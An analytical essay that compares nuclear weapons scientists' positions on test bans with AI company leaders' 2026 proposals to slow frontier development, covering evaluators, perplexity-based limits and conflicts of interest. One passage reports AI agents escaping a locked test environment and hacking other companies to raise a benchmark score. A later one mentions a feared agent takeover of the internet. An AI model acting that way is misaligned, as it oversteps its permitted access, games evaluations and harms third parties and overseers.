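In 1978 serving and retired leaders of the same laboratory disagreed about testing. Agnew defended it, while Bradbury and Mark wrote to Carter that the country could do without it. Agnew later said that he and Batzel had influenced Carter "with facts". But both sides had much the same facts and disagreed about how much uncertainty to accept. Agnew had written in 1977 that existing weapons could last at least ten years.

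Retirement had changed at least three things for Bradbury and Mark. They no longer needed the laboratory to prosper, they no longer had to answer for a warhead that failed, and they probably saw less of the latest data. Garwin signed the same letter while still a consultant to Los Alamos, so outdated information is a weak explanation for it. Either of the other two changes could still explain why Bradbury and Mark signed, but this comparison doesn't show which one mattered.

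Following the same people from one job to the next gives a weaker result. Six of the seven directors spoke about testing after they left. York and Bradbury came to think that the country could do without tests. Teller, Foster and Agnew did not, and Brown backed the limited treaty but doubted a complete ban. If the post alone had created the bias, more of them should have changed their minds after leaving. But a belief formed over ten years in a laboratory can outlast the job, so the laboratory may still have influenced the men who kept their views.

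An insider's employer may have mattered more than the kind of work he did. In 1980 Joseph Landauer, Livermore's assistant associate director for arms control, wrote a report that argued mainly against a complete test ban. He feared that Soviet bombs, being heavier and perhaps less sophisticated, would age better than American ones. Freeman Dyson's job had also been to study arms control, but at the government's disarmament agency, where he came to support the 1963 test ban treaty. Both men ended up agreeing with their employers, but two cases are weak evidence. Landauer's worry was also reasonable, since nobody in the West knew how Soviet warheads aged.

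### Los Alamos and Livermore

The day after his drive with Teller, Gray talked to Bradbury. The two directors, Teller and Bradbury, both wanted any moratorium to exempt peaceful explosions, and both reported that the British had independently developed much the same weapons as the Americans. But Teller thought a moratorium would be a disadvantage in any case. Bradbury was calmer. He had already dismissed the American lead as meaningless, and he added that the country had been wrong to insist on weapons of a precise size when the margin of error was 10% to 20%. He could accept almost any inspection of peaceful explosions, though it would be a nuisance.

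Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, most wanted to protect experimentation, and his example was a nuclear rocket. His laboratory had work besides weapons. During the moratorium, about $39 million of its $60 million budget went to weapons and $13.5 million to rockets. Plowshare, one of Livermore's main civilian hopes, needed nuclear explosions. Los Alamos depended less on tests than Livermore did, and its director worried less about losing them, as an explanation based on interest would predict.

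The difference was older than the test-ban dispute, however. Meade (2018), in *Norris Bradbury and Edward Teller*, traces it to 1945, when Bradbury decided that Los Alamos should improve its fission bombs before concentrating on a hydrogen bomb. A few months later, Teller told *Time* that the situation there was "catastrophic". Meade was writing for Los Alamos and takes Bradbury's side, complaining that the laboratory did all the work and Teller got the credit, but the quarrel itself is not in doubt. Livermore grew partly out of Teller's impatience, so from 1952 physicists who found Los Alamos too cautious could work there instead. That would have sorted people by temperament before they had to take sides on a ban.

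In 1958 some people whose profession was testing tried to stop a Livermore test called Pinon, the clean-bomb demonstration that Eisenhower had promised. Brotherhood of the Bomb quotes a May letter in which the head of testing in the Pacific urged the AEC to cancel the shot. He knew of no responsible officer who wanted to convert the stockpile to clean weapons, and thought that doing so would be "a serious crime against the citizenry of the United States". In June a group of AEC officials objected that Pinon would still produce 17 times as much fission debris as the Hiroshima bomb. None of these critics wanted testing to end, but people whose work depended on tests could evidently judge one on its merits, at least when it belonged to the other laboratory.

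The contrast between the laboratories did not last. After Agnew replaced Bradbury, both directors opposed a complete ban, though Agnew was less pessimistic than Batzel about old weapons. By 1999, when Livermore was building its giant laser, its director was more hopeful than his Los Alamos counterpart about managing without tests. Los Alamos's moderation in 1958 therefore probably owed more to Bradbury, and to the other work available to the laboratory, than to any lasting culture.

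### The quarrel over the hydrogen bomb

Rabi fits Teller's description well. In October 1957 he told Eisenhower that Soviet weapons lacked an important feature, which the Russians seemed certain to discover if they kept testing. He argued that American monitors would almost certainly detect the tests the Russians needed, so a ban would preserve the American lead. Rabi and Enrico Fermi had made the same argument to Truman eight years earlier. Rabi's case for a ban therefore predated PSAC and cannot have come from any post he held in 1957.

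Teller meant his remark to discredit his opponents, but it applies equally to him. In October 1945 he wrote to Fermi that if a hydrogen bomb was possible, "it is out of our powers to prevent it" (Galison and Bernstein, *In Any Light*, 1989). This was seven years before Livermore opened and almost thirteen before he became its director, so running the laboratory cannot have taught him that restraint was futile. But the hydrogen bomb had been his project since 1942, and he had worked on almost nothing else for the last year of the war. His conviction and his personal stake had developed together and were already inseparable by 1945.

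Galison and Bernstein found from letters and reports of the time that most of the leading scientists in the hydrogen bomb debate changed sides, some more than once. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence endorsed the weapon during the war and opposed it on moral grounds in late 1945. Fermi was urging work on it again by early 1947, then turned against it in October 1949, just as Lawrence was campaigning for it. Teller was the most consistent. Galison and Bernstein wrote partly to correct the popular picture of two fixed camps, which they blame on historians who relied too heavily on the transcript of Oppenheimer's 1954 security hearing, where everyone had a reason to look consistent.

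Opinions were still changing in 1949–50, so the stand a person took then predicts less than Teller supposed. Seaborg does not fit the pattern, because in October 1949 he told Oppenheimer that he deplored the prospect of a hydrogen bomb but could not conclude that the country should not build one. Garwin helped to design the first hydrogen bomb and later argued that the country did not need tests. Nine of the fifteen people in the table were too junior in 1949 to have a say, had not yet entered the field, or left no clear record of where they stood.

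"Invariably wrong" was unfair, too. In the hydrogen bomb design debated in 1949, the fuel would have lost heat too fast to keep burning. Nobody knew how to get round this until 1951, when Teller helped find a different design. The opponents' technical doubts had been sound, even though a hydrogen bomb proved possible.

Teller and Rabi formed their convictions before they took the posts they held in the late 1950s, which counts against the idea that those posts had captured them. This reasoning does not apply to most of the later directors, who formed their opinions inside the laboratories.

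### What they thought of the Soviet Union

In a 1962 book, the political scientist Robert Gilpin made the best-known attempt to sort the scientists by their beliefs. FAS's *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy* summarises his three schools. The control school wanted international control of atomic energy. The school of finite containment accepted that America needed nuclear weapons to contain the Soviet Union, but was reluctant to keep building more powerful ones. The school of infinite containment, which included Teller and Lawrence, thought the arms race would go on until the two countries settled their political differences.

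Gilpin's scheme describes the argument well but explains it less well, because he classified people by the ideas they expressed. Saying that Teller opposed a ban because he believed in infinite containment is therefore nearly circular. The schools also didn't separate people cleanly. Oppenheimer belonged to two of them, either at different times or at once, and Lawrence went to Geneva in 1958 and accepted an agreement that Teller thought dangerous.

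Even so, opinions about Moscow did divide the witnesses in 1963. The U.S. Naval Institute's 1966 article *Nuclear Weapons Debate* treats a person's view of the Cold War as probably the best guide to his position on nuclear forces. According to the F.A.S. Newsletter, much of the questioning at the Senate hearings was about whether the United States and the Soviet Union had any interests in common. Kennedy's officials suggested five reasons why the Soviets might have signed the treaty, including the cost of arms, fear of war and rivalry with China. Teller suggested a sixth reason, that the Soviets had already learned what they needed from their own tests.

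But an insider could want a ban without trusting the Soviets at all. Rabi wanted one to stop them from learning more. York told the senators that a Soviet attack could have killed some millions of Americans in the early 1950s and might kill 100 million by the mid-1960s. The United States had been testing and had been ahead of the Soviets throughout that period.

In 1978 distrust of the Soviet Union should have mattered less, because the main technical question was whether old American bombs would still work. Insiders disagreed about that too. Distrust may have contributed indirectly, since somebody who expects an attack will demand a more reliable weapon. But it cannot explain why they disagreed about whether engineers could rebuild a warhead well enough without testing it.

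Friends and colleagues may have mattered as much as beliefs. In a 1992 article, *The Emergence of Cooperation*, the political scientist Emanuel Adler argued that a community of American strategists and scientists developed a common theory of arms control around 1960, then carried it into Kennedy's government and, through meetings abroad, to Soviet scientists. Adler reconstructed this from the group's writings and careers. His account fits what York said about the circle in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that drew Garwin in. It has the same weakness as Gilpin's, though, because shared beliefs partly define such a community, and belonging to it did not commit anyone to a complete ban.

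Opponents of a ban had also noticed that the people around a scientist could affect his judgement. During the Geneva talks, Morse reported to Strauss that Bacher and James Fisk, who led the American team, had been "swept away" by enthusiasm for an agreement. If working among bomb designers can bend a physicist's judgement, spending six weeks with people who badly want a treaty can too.

### What the laboratories' staff thought

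Directors and famous dissenters are a tiny and unusual part of the weapons world. Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist and former anti-nuclear activist, moved to Livermore in 1987 to study the laboratory's more ordinary staff. MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture* reports that he found more political variety than he expected, including liberals who had opposed the Vietnam War and President Reagan's policies. This counts against the idea that the laboratory simply recruited hawks.

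Gusterson thought that nuclear tests were a rite of passage that did much to turn physicists into weapons scientists. A designer who correctly predicted a test's result earned standing among colleagues and came to feel that people could control these weapons. MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997) describes three men he interviewed who had watched above-ground explosions. One found the sight impressive and interesting. Another was stunned by it and had misgivings ever afterwards. The third crouched in terror and eventually stopped working on weapons.

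The third man's story is an example of selection. He had the same training as the others and could talk about bombs as well as they could, but he left, which presumably made the remaining staff's average opinion of the laboratory's work slightly higher. The rite of passage is closer to capture, because it can lead an honest person to feel that tests are indispensable without anyone mentioning the budget.

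Gusterson's method had limits. Secrecy kept him from watching people at work, so he relied on interviews, as the Danny Reviews review of *Nuclear Rites* notes. He studied one laboratory at the end of the Cold War and did not compare its scientists with physicists elsewhere. The *Technology Review* critic, who opposed the laboratory's work, complained that Gusterson described what people believed without asking whether they were right.

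Gusterson found that the test ban treaty of the 1990s split Livermore by age. Older scientists still thought they had to explode bombs to test them, while younger ones thought they could simulate some of what a test would show. Younger scientists had longer careers ahead of them in the new programme, so self-interest could explain the split. They were probably also more comfortable with the computers, so expertise could explain it equally well.

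The best survey of laboratory staff dates from about the same time. For *Public Perspectives of Nuclear Weapons in the Post-Cold War Environment* (1994), Jenkins-Smith, Herron and Barke questioned 1,226 randomly chosen technical staff at four national laboratories. They put the same questions to 1,155 members of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of nuclear weapons policy, and to 1,301 members of the public. Respondents rated, from 1 to 7, how important underground testing was to the safety of American weapons.

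| Group | Average score | Share above the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory staff | 4.2 | 48% |
| General public | 4.4 | 50% |
| Union of Concerned Scientists | 2.4 | under 25% |

Laboratory staff were no keener on testing than the public. About two-thirds of them wanted the government to spend less on developing and testing new weapons. But 82% thought it important for the country to keep some nuclear weapons, compared with 63% of the public.

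About half of the laboratory staff surveyed by Jenkins-Smith and colleagues did not agree with the directors. This counts against the idea that the directors were unanimous because everyone with inside knowledge could see that tests were essential. But the survey did not cover Livermore, and two of its four laboratories, Pacific Northwest and Lawrence Berkeley, do not design weapons, so many respondents will have known little about warheads. The question was also about safety rather than reliability, and the survey took place after the Cold War had ended and testing had stopped. Sandia funded it, though the results give little support to the case for testing. A survey of Livermore's designers in 1978 would be much better evidence.

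### Kidder, DeWitt and the price of dissent

Ray Kidder and Hugh DeWitt both argued that the United States could stop testing while they worked at Livermore, so employment there did not decide what people thought. It may still have influenced people's views, since Livermore had more than 7,000 employees in 1983 and very few of them said publicly that testing could stop.

DeWitt is easier to explain. He was a theorist in the physics department who studied dense plasmas, so the laboratory paid his salary but his research hardly depended on tests. He also had a field in which he could publish. Many weapons designers did not, and if they left they might be unable to tell a new employer what they had done. Gusterson said they had "mortgaged their careers" to national defence. A reputation elsewhere made dissent less risky, but it did not push people towards a ban. Teller and Lawrence, who opposed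 one, were more famous than almost anyone who supported it.

Kidder worked with the classified evidence on weapon failures, and his experience shows the obstacles a dissenter faced. In February 1982 he asked a University of California advisory committee to examine whether reliable weapons required tests. According to DeWitt, after months of prodding the university refused to authorise a study. By 1987 a university committee had studied the subject and supported the laboratories on the main technical points.

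Kidder got a better hearing in May 1993, when Hazel O'Leary, the energy secretary, called the laboratory directors to Washington for two days to explain why they needed more tests. They brought a full-size model of a bomb, cut in half. The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* recounts that O'Leary had also invited Kidder and two other physicists who favoured a ban, to the directors' consternation, so that she could watch the two sides argue. Gilpin had recommended a similar approach in 1962.

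The dissenters made mistakes that suited their own side. DeWitt wrote that Teller had told Eisenhower in 1957 that the Soviets could hide a 300-kiloton explosion, but Albert Latter did not produce that figure until 1959. DeWitt also wrote that the laboratories had "prevailed" in 1963 by keeping underground tests legal, but Khrushchev's refusal of inspections was a major reason those tests stayed legal. DeWitt's errors favored the side his employer opposed, so an error that favors one side is poor evidence that an employer has captured the expert who made it.

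DeWitt was fair to his colleagues, however. In the early 1980s, when officials in Washington were spreading stories that the Soviets had repeatedly broken the 150-kiloton limit, he wrote that people in the laboratories were honest and did not believe them. Michael May, a former director of Livermore who still worked there, wrote in a letter that classified studies had found no evidence of cheating, although such evidence would have helped the case of a laboratory that wanted to test larger weapons. Milo Nordyke, who ran Livermore's work on verification, was just as restrained. He suggested that a large cavity might make a 10-kiloton explosion look like 0.2 kilotons, a reduction by a factor of 50, although the Sterling experiment had already measured a factor of about 70.

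Technical background predicts which side an insider took no better than fame does. In 1963 several witnesses remarked that Teller had worked "single-mindedly" on bombs and knew less about the radars and computers that missile defence would need. Brown and York, who had moved on to whole weapon systems, thought tests mattered less. This apparent division between bomb experts and systems experts no longer held by 1978, when two of the three men who told Carter that tests were unnecessary had spent a quarter of a century in charge of bomb design.

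### Who asked for the weapons, and who reached the president

If Solly Zuckerman was right that weapons scientists drove the arms race with their proposals, their advice on a ban was only part of their influence, because every new idea created a reason for more tests. DeWitt made the same complaint about the X-ray laser, which would take years or decades to develop and would rule out a treaty until then. Zuckerman was generalising from what he had seen in office, so he was a good witness to how proposals reached ministers, but he could not know what the armed forces would have asked for by themselves.

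The American evidence for Zuckerman's account is mixed. The AEC wanted clean bombs more than the military did, which fits his account, but Bradbury's complaint that the military was telling Los Alamos what to build does not. By the early 1980s, the officials in charge spoke openly of expansion. General William Hoover, who ran the Energy Department's weapons office, jokingly described his programme to a friendly House subcommittee as a corporation with a "product line". He asked for about 15% more research staff than a couple of years earlier, and for more underground tests. His testimony shows that the institution had an interest, which nobody doubted, but not whether that interest changed what any scientist believed about a warhead.

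The historian Benjamin Greene focused more on who got to speak to the president. *Eisenhower, Science Advice, and the Nuclear Test-Ban Debate, 1945-1963* draws on long research in government archives and private papers, according to WorldCat. Greene concluded that Eisenhower strongly wanted a ban and met continual resistance from his early scientific advisers. According to Snead's review, the book claims that Strauss kept almost all dissenting opinion from Eisenhower until PSAC arrived in 1957. After that, the scientists' disagreements prevented Eisenhower from settling on a coherent policy.

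There is good evidence that Eisenhower was open to a test moratorium. In May 1954 he told his National Security Council that one might help a country that everyone took for "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers", according to the National Security Archive. But Strauss had less control over the advice Eisenhower received than Greene's account suggests. Rabi had reached Eisenhower by August 1956. A reviewer quoted by the bookseller Fishpond called Greene's conclusions "bound to be controversial" because of what they implied about Eisenhower's control of his own government. Eisenhower could have asked for other advice before 1957 if he had wanted it.

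If Greene is even partly right, capture could have happened without biasing any scientist's judgement. Teller and Rabi could both have been sincere, and the president would still have heard an unbalanced argument because the head of the agency that ran the tests chose most of the speakers.

### Separating capture, judgement and selection

The predictors are hard to separate because they usually came together. Bethe had a university chair, a seat on PSAC, little need for tests and a record of opposing the hydrogen bomb, and any of these could explain why he wanted a ban. Foster had almost none of them. Even if each of the table's five predictors had only two possible values, there would be 32 combinations, and the table has only fifteen people. Only the people who do not fit the pattern help much in separating the predictors, such as Seaborg at the head of the AEC, Bradbury in 1963, Lawrence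 at Geneva, and Kidder and DeWitt.

Those cases rule out the crudest version of capture, in which people believed whatever their employer needed. They also count against the laboratories' own explanation, that competent people who knew the secret evidence reached the same conclusion, because Mark and Garwin knew that evidence as well as anyone. Selection certainly happened. Livermore attracted people who found Los Alamos too slow, and the frightened man gave up weapons work. But Gusterson's liberals and the divided staff in the 1993–94 survey suggest that people at the laboratories still disagreed despite this selection.

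The directors seem to have been more united than the people who worked for them. Perhaps the university and the government promoted only people who already believed in testing, or perhaps the job changed them, because a director has to defend a budget and vouch for warheads. To tell which, one would need to know what the directors thought before they were in line for the post. If a physicist doubted the need for tests but came to believe they were essential after taking charge of a laboratory, that would be good evidence of capture, or at least of the effect of responsibility. None of the seven is known to have done that. York and Bradbury, the two who clearly changed their minds, both became less supportive of testing.

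## How far does the precedent apply to people inside AI companies?

None of the seven weapons directors publicly supported a complete test ban while running a design laboratory. In 2026 the leaders of several AI companies appeared to do the opposite when they asked governments to limit the companies' work. On 12 September the four biggest companies endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Officials still face the problem they had with test bans, because the people who know most about the danger work for companies with a stake in the government's response.

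The danger these leaders stress most is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models with less and less human guidance. The worry became more concrete in July, when OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

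### What the insiders proposed

A week later, staff at the leading companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Willison (2026) gives a slightly later count of 1,324 signatures, including that of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The signatories wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (reprinted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). OpenAI itself endorsed the idea, so its employees who signed were not defying their employer as Kidder and DeWitt had defied Livermore.

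Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a plan in September and a fuller one on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on using AI to build AI, and a slower pace at the frontier. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also published a proposal on 30 November, eight days after Pachocki suggested a way to measure progress.

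| Proposal, 2026 | What it would restrict | What it would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Employee statement, July | Nothing yet | All current development |
| Pachocki, 22 November | Models past an agreed limit, until people can understand and monitor them better | Development up to the limit |
| Amodei, 30 November | Use of a new model to develop the next one, for 60 to 90 days; any training or release the government blocks | Other training and releases |
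| Altman and Brockman, 30 November | AI that exceeds people by more than an agreed amount, until companies prove their safeguards | Smarter AI up to each limit |

All four proposals would let the companies keep building more capable AI, much as Libby and Teller's 1958 plan to limit fallout would have let nuclear testing continue. The two men hoped their plan would head off a complete halt to testing. Amodei also rejects a complete halt to AI development, calling it "infeasible and undesirable", but for different reasons. He writes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The similarity between the proposals' terms is not evidence that their motives were similar.

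### Dependence on the work

Weapons laboratories needed tests to develop new designs, and AI companies need new models because their rivals will soon have them. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Anthropic sold shares to the public in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. Investors who paid that price presumably expect better products.

This dependence does not determine what people inside the companies think. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) relays reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones. Staff at the nuclear laboratories were also more divided than their directors in the 1993–94 survey. In both cases, a government that consulted only the leaders would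 have missed much of the disagreement.

### Benefits that require continuing

Lawrence and Teller told Eisenhower that more testing would lead to a clean bomb, without the fallout that made people object to tests. AI leaders also promise benefits from continuing development. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. This promise differs from that of the clean bomb because curing diseases would not make AI any less dangerous.

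Amodei's argument about safety research is a closer parallel. He thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". On this view, the companies had to build riskier models to learn how to make them safe, much as the laboratories supposedly had to keep testing to make bombs clean. But unlike Lawrence and Teller, who wanted to keep testing, Amodei wants to slow down now, because he thinks an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the danger.

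Bethe learned how weak the clean-bomb promise was by asking Harold Brown at Livermore. Officials could likewise ask safety researchers in private what they would do with an extra year and how likely it would be to work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that careful work can make the risks very small. Amodei may still be right, but the most important claim in his essay rests largely on his own judgement.

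### Secrets and outside evaluators

Classification kept most critics of the weapons laboratories from seeing the evidence. Commercial secrecy similarly limits what outsiders can see of AI companies' unreleased models and training methods. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's measurements of its own progress even though they would show competitors more clearly where it stood. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with his company's figures, and his *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) notes that companies rarely share this kind of data. The disclosures were useful but voluntary, and each company chose what to disclose.

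Amodei's remedy is to let outside evaluators work inside each company with much the same access as employees. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. The evaluators could give a government a second source of advice, as PSAC did for Eisenhower.

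Access alone would not make AI evaluators independent. The University of California committee that backed Livermore in 1987 had plenty of access, but it also advised the university that managed the laboratory. The evaluators' independence will depend a good deal on who appoints and pays them, and whether they can publish a finding the company dislikes. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators voluntarily, and Amodei wants a law to require them. In November, California unveiled a proposal for independent monitors, according to Hashim and colleagues.

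### A limit that depends on how one counts

Pachocki based his proposal on something developers already measure. A language model first learns to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −log p. The model's loss is the average of these values over a long text, and its perplexity is e raised to that average. A loss of 0.7 gives a perplexity of about 2, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

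Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from progress in this kind of prediction, and expects more such abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. He proposes that companies agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not cross a limit until they have reached a specific milestone in monitoring AI.

Davidmanheim (2026) objected the same day, pointing out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 700. One company divides the passage into 1,000 tokens, so its loss per token is 0.70. The other divides it into 1,250, so its loss per token is 0.56, and its model would seem far past a limit that the first has only just reached. Dividing by the number of characters would fix this, but the companies would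 still have to agree on a text. OpenAI used its own code, which its rivals do not have.

The argument about tokens resembles the 1959 American-Soviet quarrel over seismic formulas, but it should be easier to settle because it is about units rather than an unknown fact of nature.

Kaplan's objection is harder to fix. Companies measure this kind of loss before reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that teaches a model skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Kaplan argues that loss therefore misses much of what makes a model capable. He also thinks companies could easily game the measure, and that a limit on it would push them toward more reinforcement learning. Something similar happened after the 1963 treaty, when weapons development continued underground.

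Kaplan's criticism served Anthropic's interests, since a limit on loss per token would restrict Anthropic before OpenAI. But he is right that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, whatever his motive, and he also offered to collaborate on shared measures. Pachocki had allowed for measurements other than perplexity from the start. The two chief scientists disagree more about what a shared limit should measure than about whether to have one, and outsiders can judge much of that disagreement without knowing either man's motives.

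### Who would benefit from the limits?

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that startups could not afford to meet its requirements, which he described as "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". Bolt (2026) reported in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* that Sacks had asked in September why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down.

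Others distrust the companies for different reasons. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition is dangerous but asks whether the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, thinks the big companies have joined a "hype train" about self-improvement, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*.

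The companies answer that nobody can slow down alone for long. Amodei writes that only a law can ensure that everyone complies, and that some kinds of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support. Anthropic has taken some steps alone. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as intended). After training each model that advances the frontier, it will also wait 14 days before using that model in research to make later models more capable.

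That wait is less than a quarter of the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. The gap does little to settle the argument, because a company would choose a short wait for itself and a longer one for everybody whether it feared falling behind or mainly wanted to slow its rivals.

The details of the plan count against the simplest version of Sacks's charge. Amodei wants states to be free to pass stricter laws than the federal one, and says obeying the law should not protect a company from lawsuits. Large companies seeking cheap and predictable rules would usually want the opposite. He also favours exempting smaller companies, and cites two state laws that apply only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and security, startups dispute that these exemptions spare them the extra work.

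The charge better fits Anthropic's call in the summer for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's. A crackdown would protect Anthropic from cheaper imitators. Willison quotes the company as citing the risk of cyberattacks and biological attacks and the danger that authoritarian governments would overtake the United States. He also quotes its statement that it had never advocated banning models that anyone can download.

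Some people who signed the July statement resent the suspicion. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026) says he signed because he agreed with the statement, and believes that everyone he knows who signed was sincere. He may well be right, but sincere experts can still mislead. Teller was probably sincere about the clean bomb, and Eisenhower still got a misleading account of it.

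The test-ban record suggests that asking insiders what would change their position is more useful than asking whether they mean what they say. In 1958 Wiesner learned, by asking Quarles, that better monitoring would not end the Pentagon's wish for small tests. Officials could similarly ask an AI company which test result would make it stop training a model, and write down the answer before the test. Amodei has promised to stop if he comes to believe that safe AI is impossible, and that promise would be much easier to check if he also named such a result.

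### Where the nuclear lessons weaken

The largest difference is that AI leaders are asking for limits. Carl Romney and Livermore's leaders made errors that favoured continued testing, so a cautious official might have learned to discount warnings from that side. That rule helps little when a company's leader warns about the company's own product, because the warning could bring restrictions but also advertises the product's power to customers and investors. The rule still applies when Amodei opposes a complete halt, since he runs a company that would have to stop work. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* likewise calls for limits on superintelligence but describes continuing to build smarter AI as "imperative".

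AI staff may also own part of their company, whereas nobody at Livermore had an ownership stake in the weapons work. The charge that the laboratories' leaders were defending a payroll was too crude, but a charge of financial self-interest might be fairer against someone who owns many shares in an AI company. An investigator would have to find out what that person owned. Shares also weaken the lesson of Bradbury's dissent in retirement, because a former AI employee who keeps shares still has a financial stake.

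Owning shares in an AI company does not necessarily give someone a reason to oppose every limit. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its waiting period. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors did not think the delay would seriously hurt the company.

Commercial competition changes the value of a second opinion from a rival laboratory. Los Alamos and Livermore were rivals with the same owner, but Anthropic and OpenAI compete for customers, and Kaplan published his objections to Pachocki's measure within two weeks. Rival AI companies may therefore be less likely to take the same side than the weapons laboratories were, at least when a rule would affect them differently. Their interests would be much closer on a rule that burdened startups and spared them both. Competition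 also makes restraint harder, because a president could order both weapons laboratories to stop testing, while Amodei is still asking for a law that would let the government block an AI company's training.

Outside experts can study many AI models directly, which they could never do with a warhead. Claims about released models are more like those about seismic detection, which scientists around the world could check against their own records. Claims about unreleased models are more like the dispute over weapon reliability, where Kidder mattered so much because he had a security clearance. Unfortunately, the proposed limits mostly concern new models, which outsiders usually see last.

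There may also be less time to find out who is right about AI. Seismologists took more than a decade to show that Romney's earthquake estimates were badly wrong. In September 2026 Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of badly behaved AI agents might be able to take over the internet. A government that waits for technical evidence to settle the argument will act too late if he is right. If he is wrong, that should be clear by autumn 2027, far sooner than anyone could judge the predictions about test bans.
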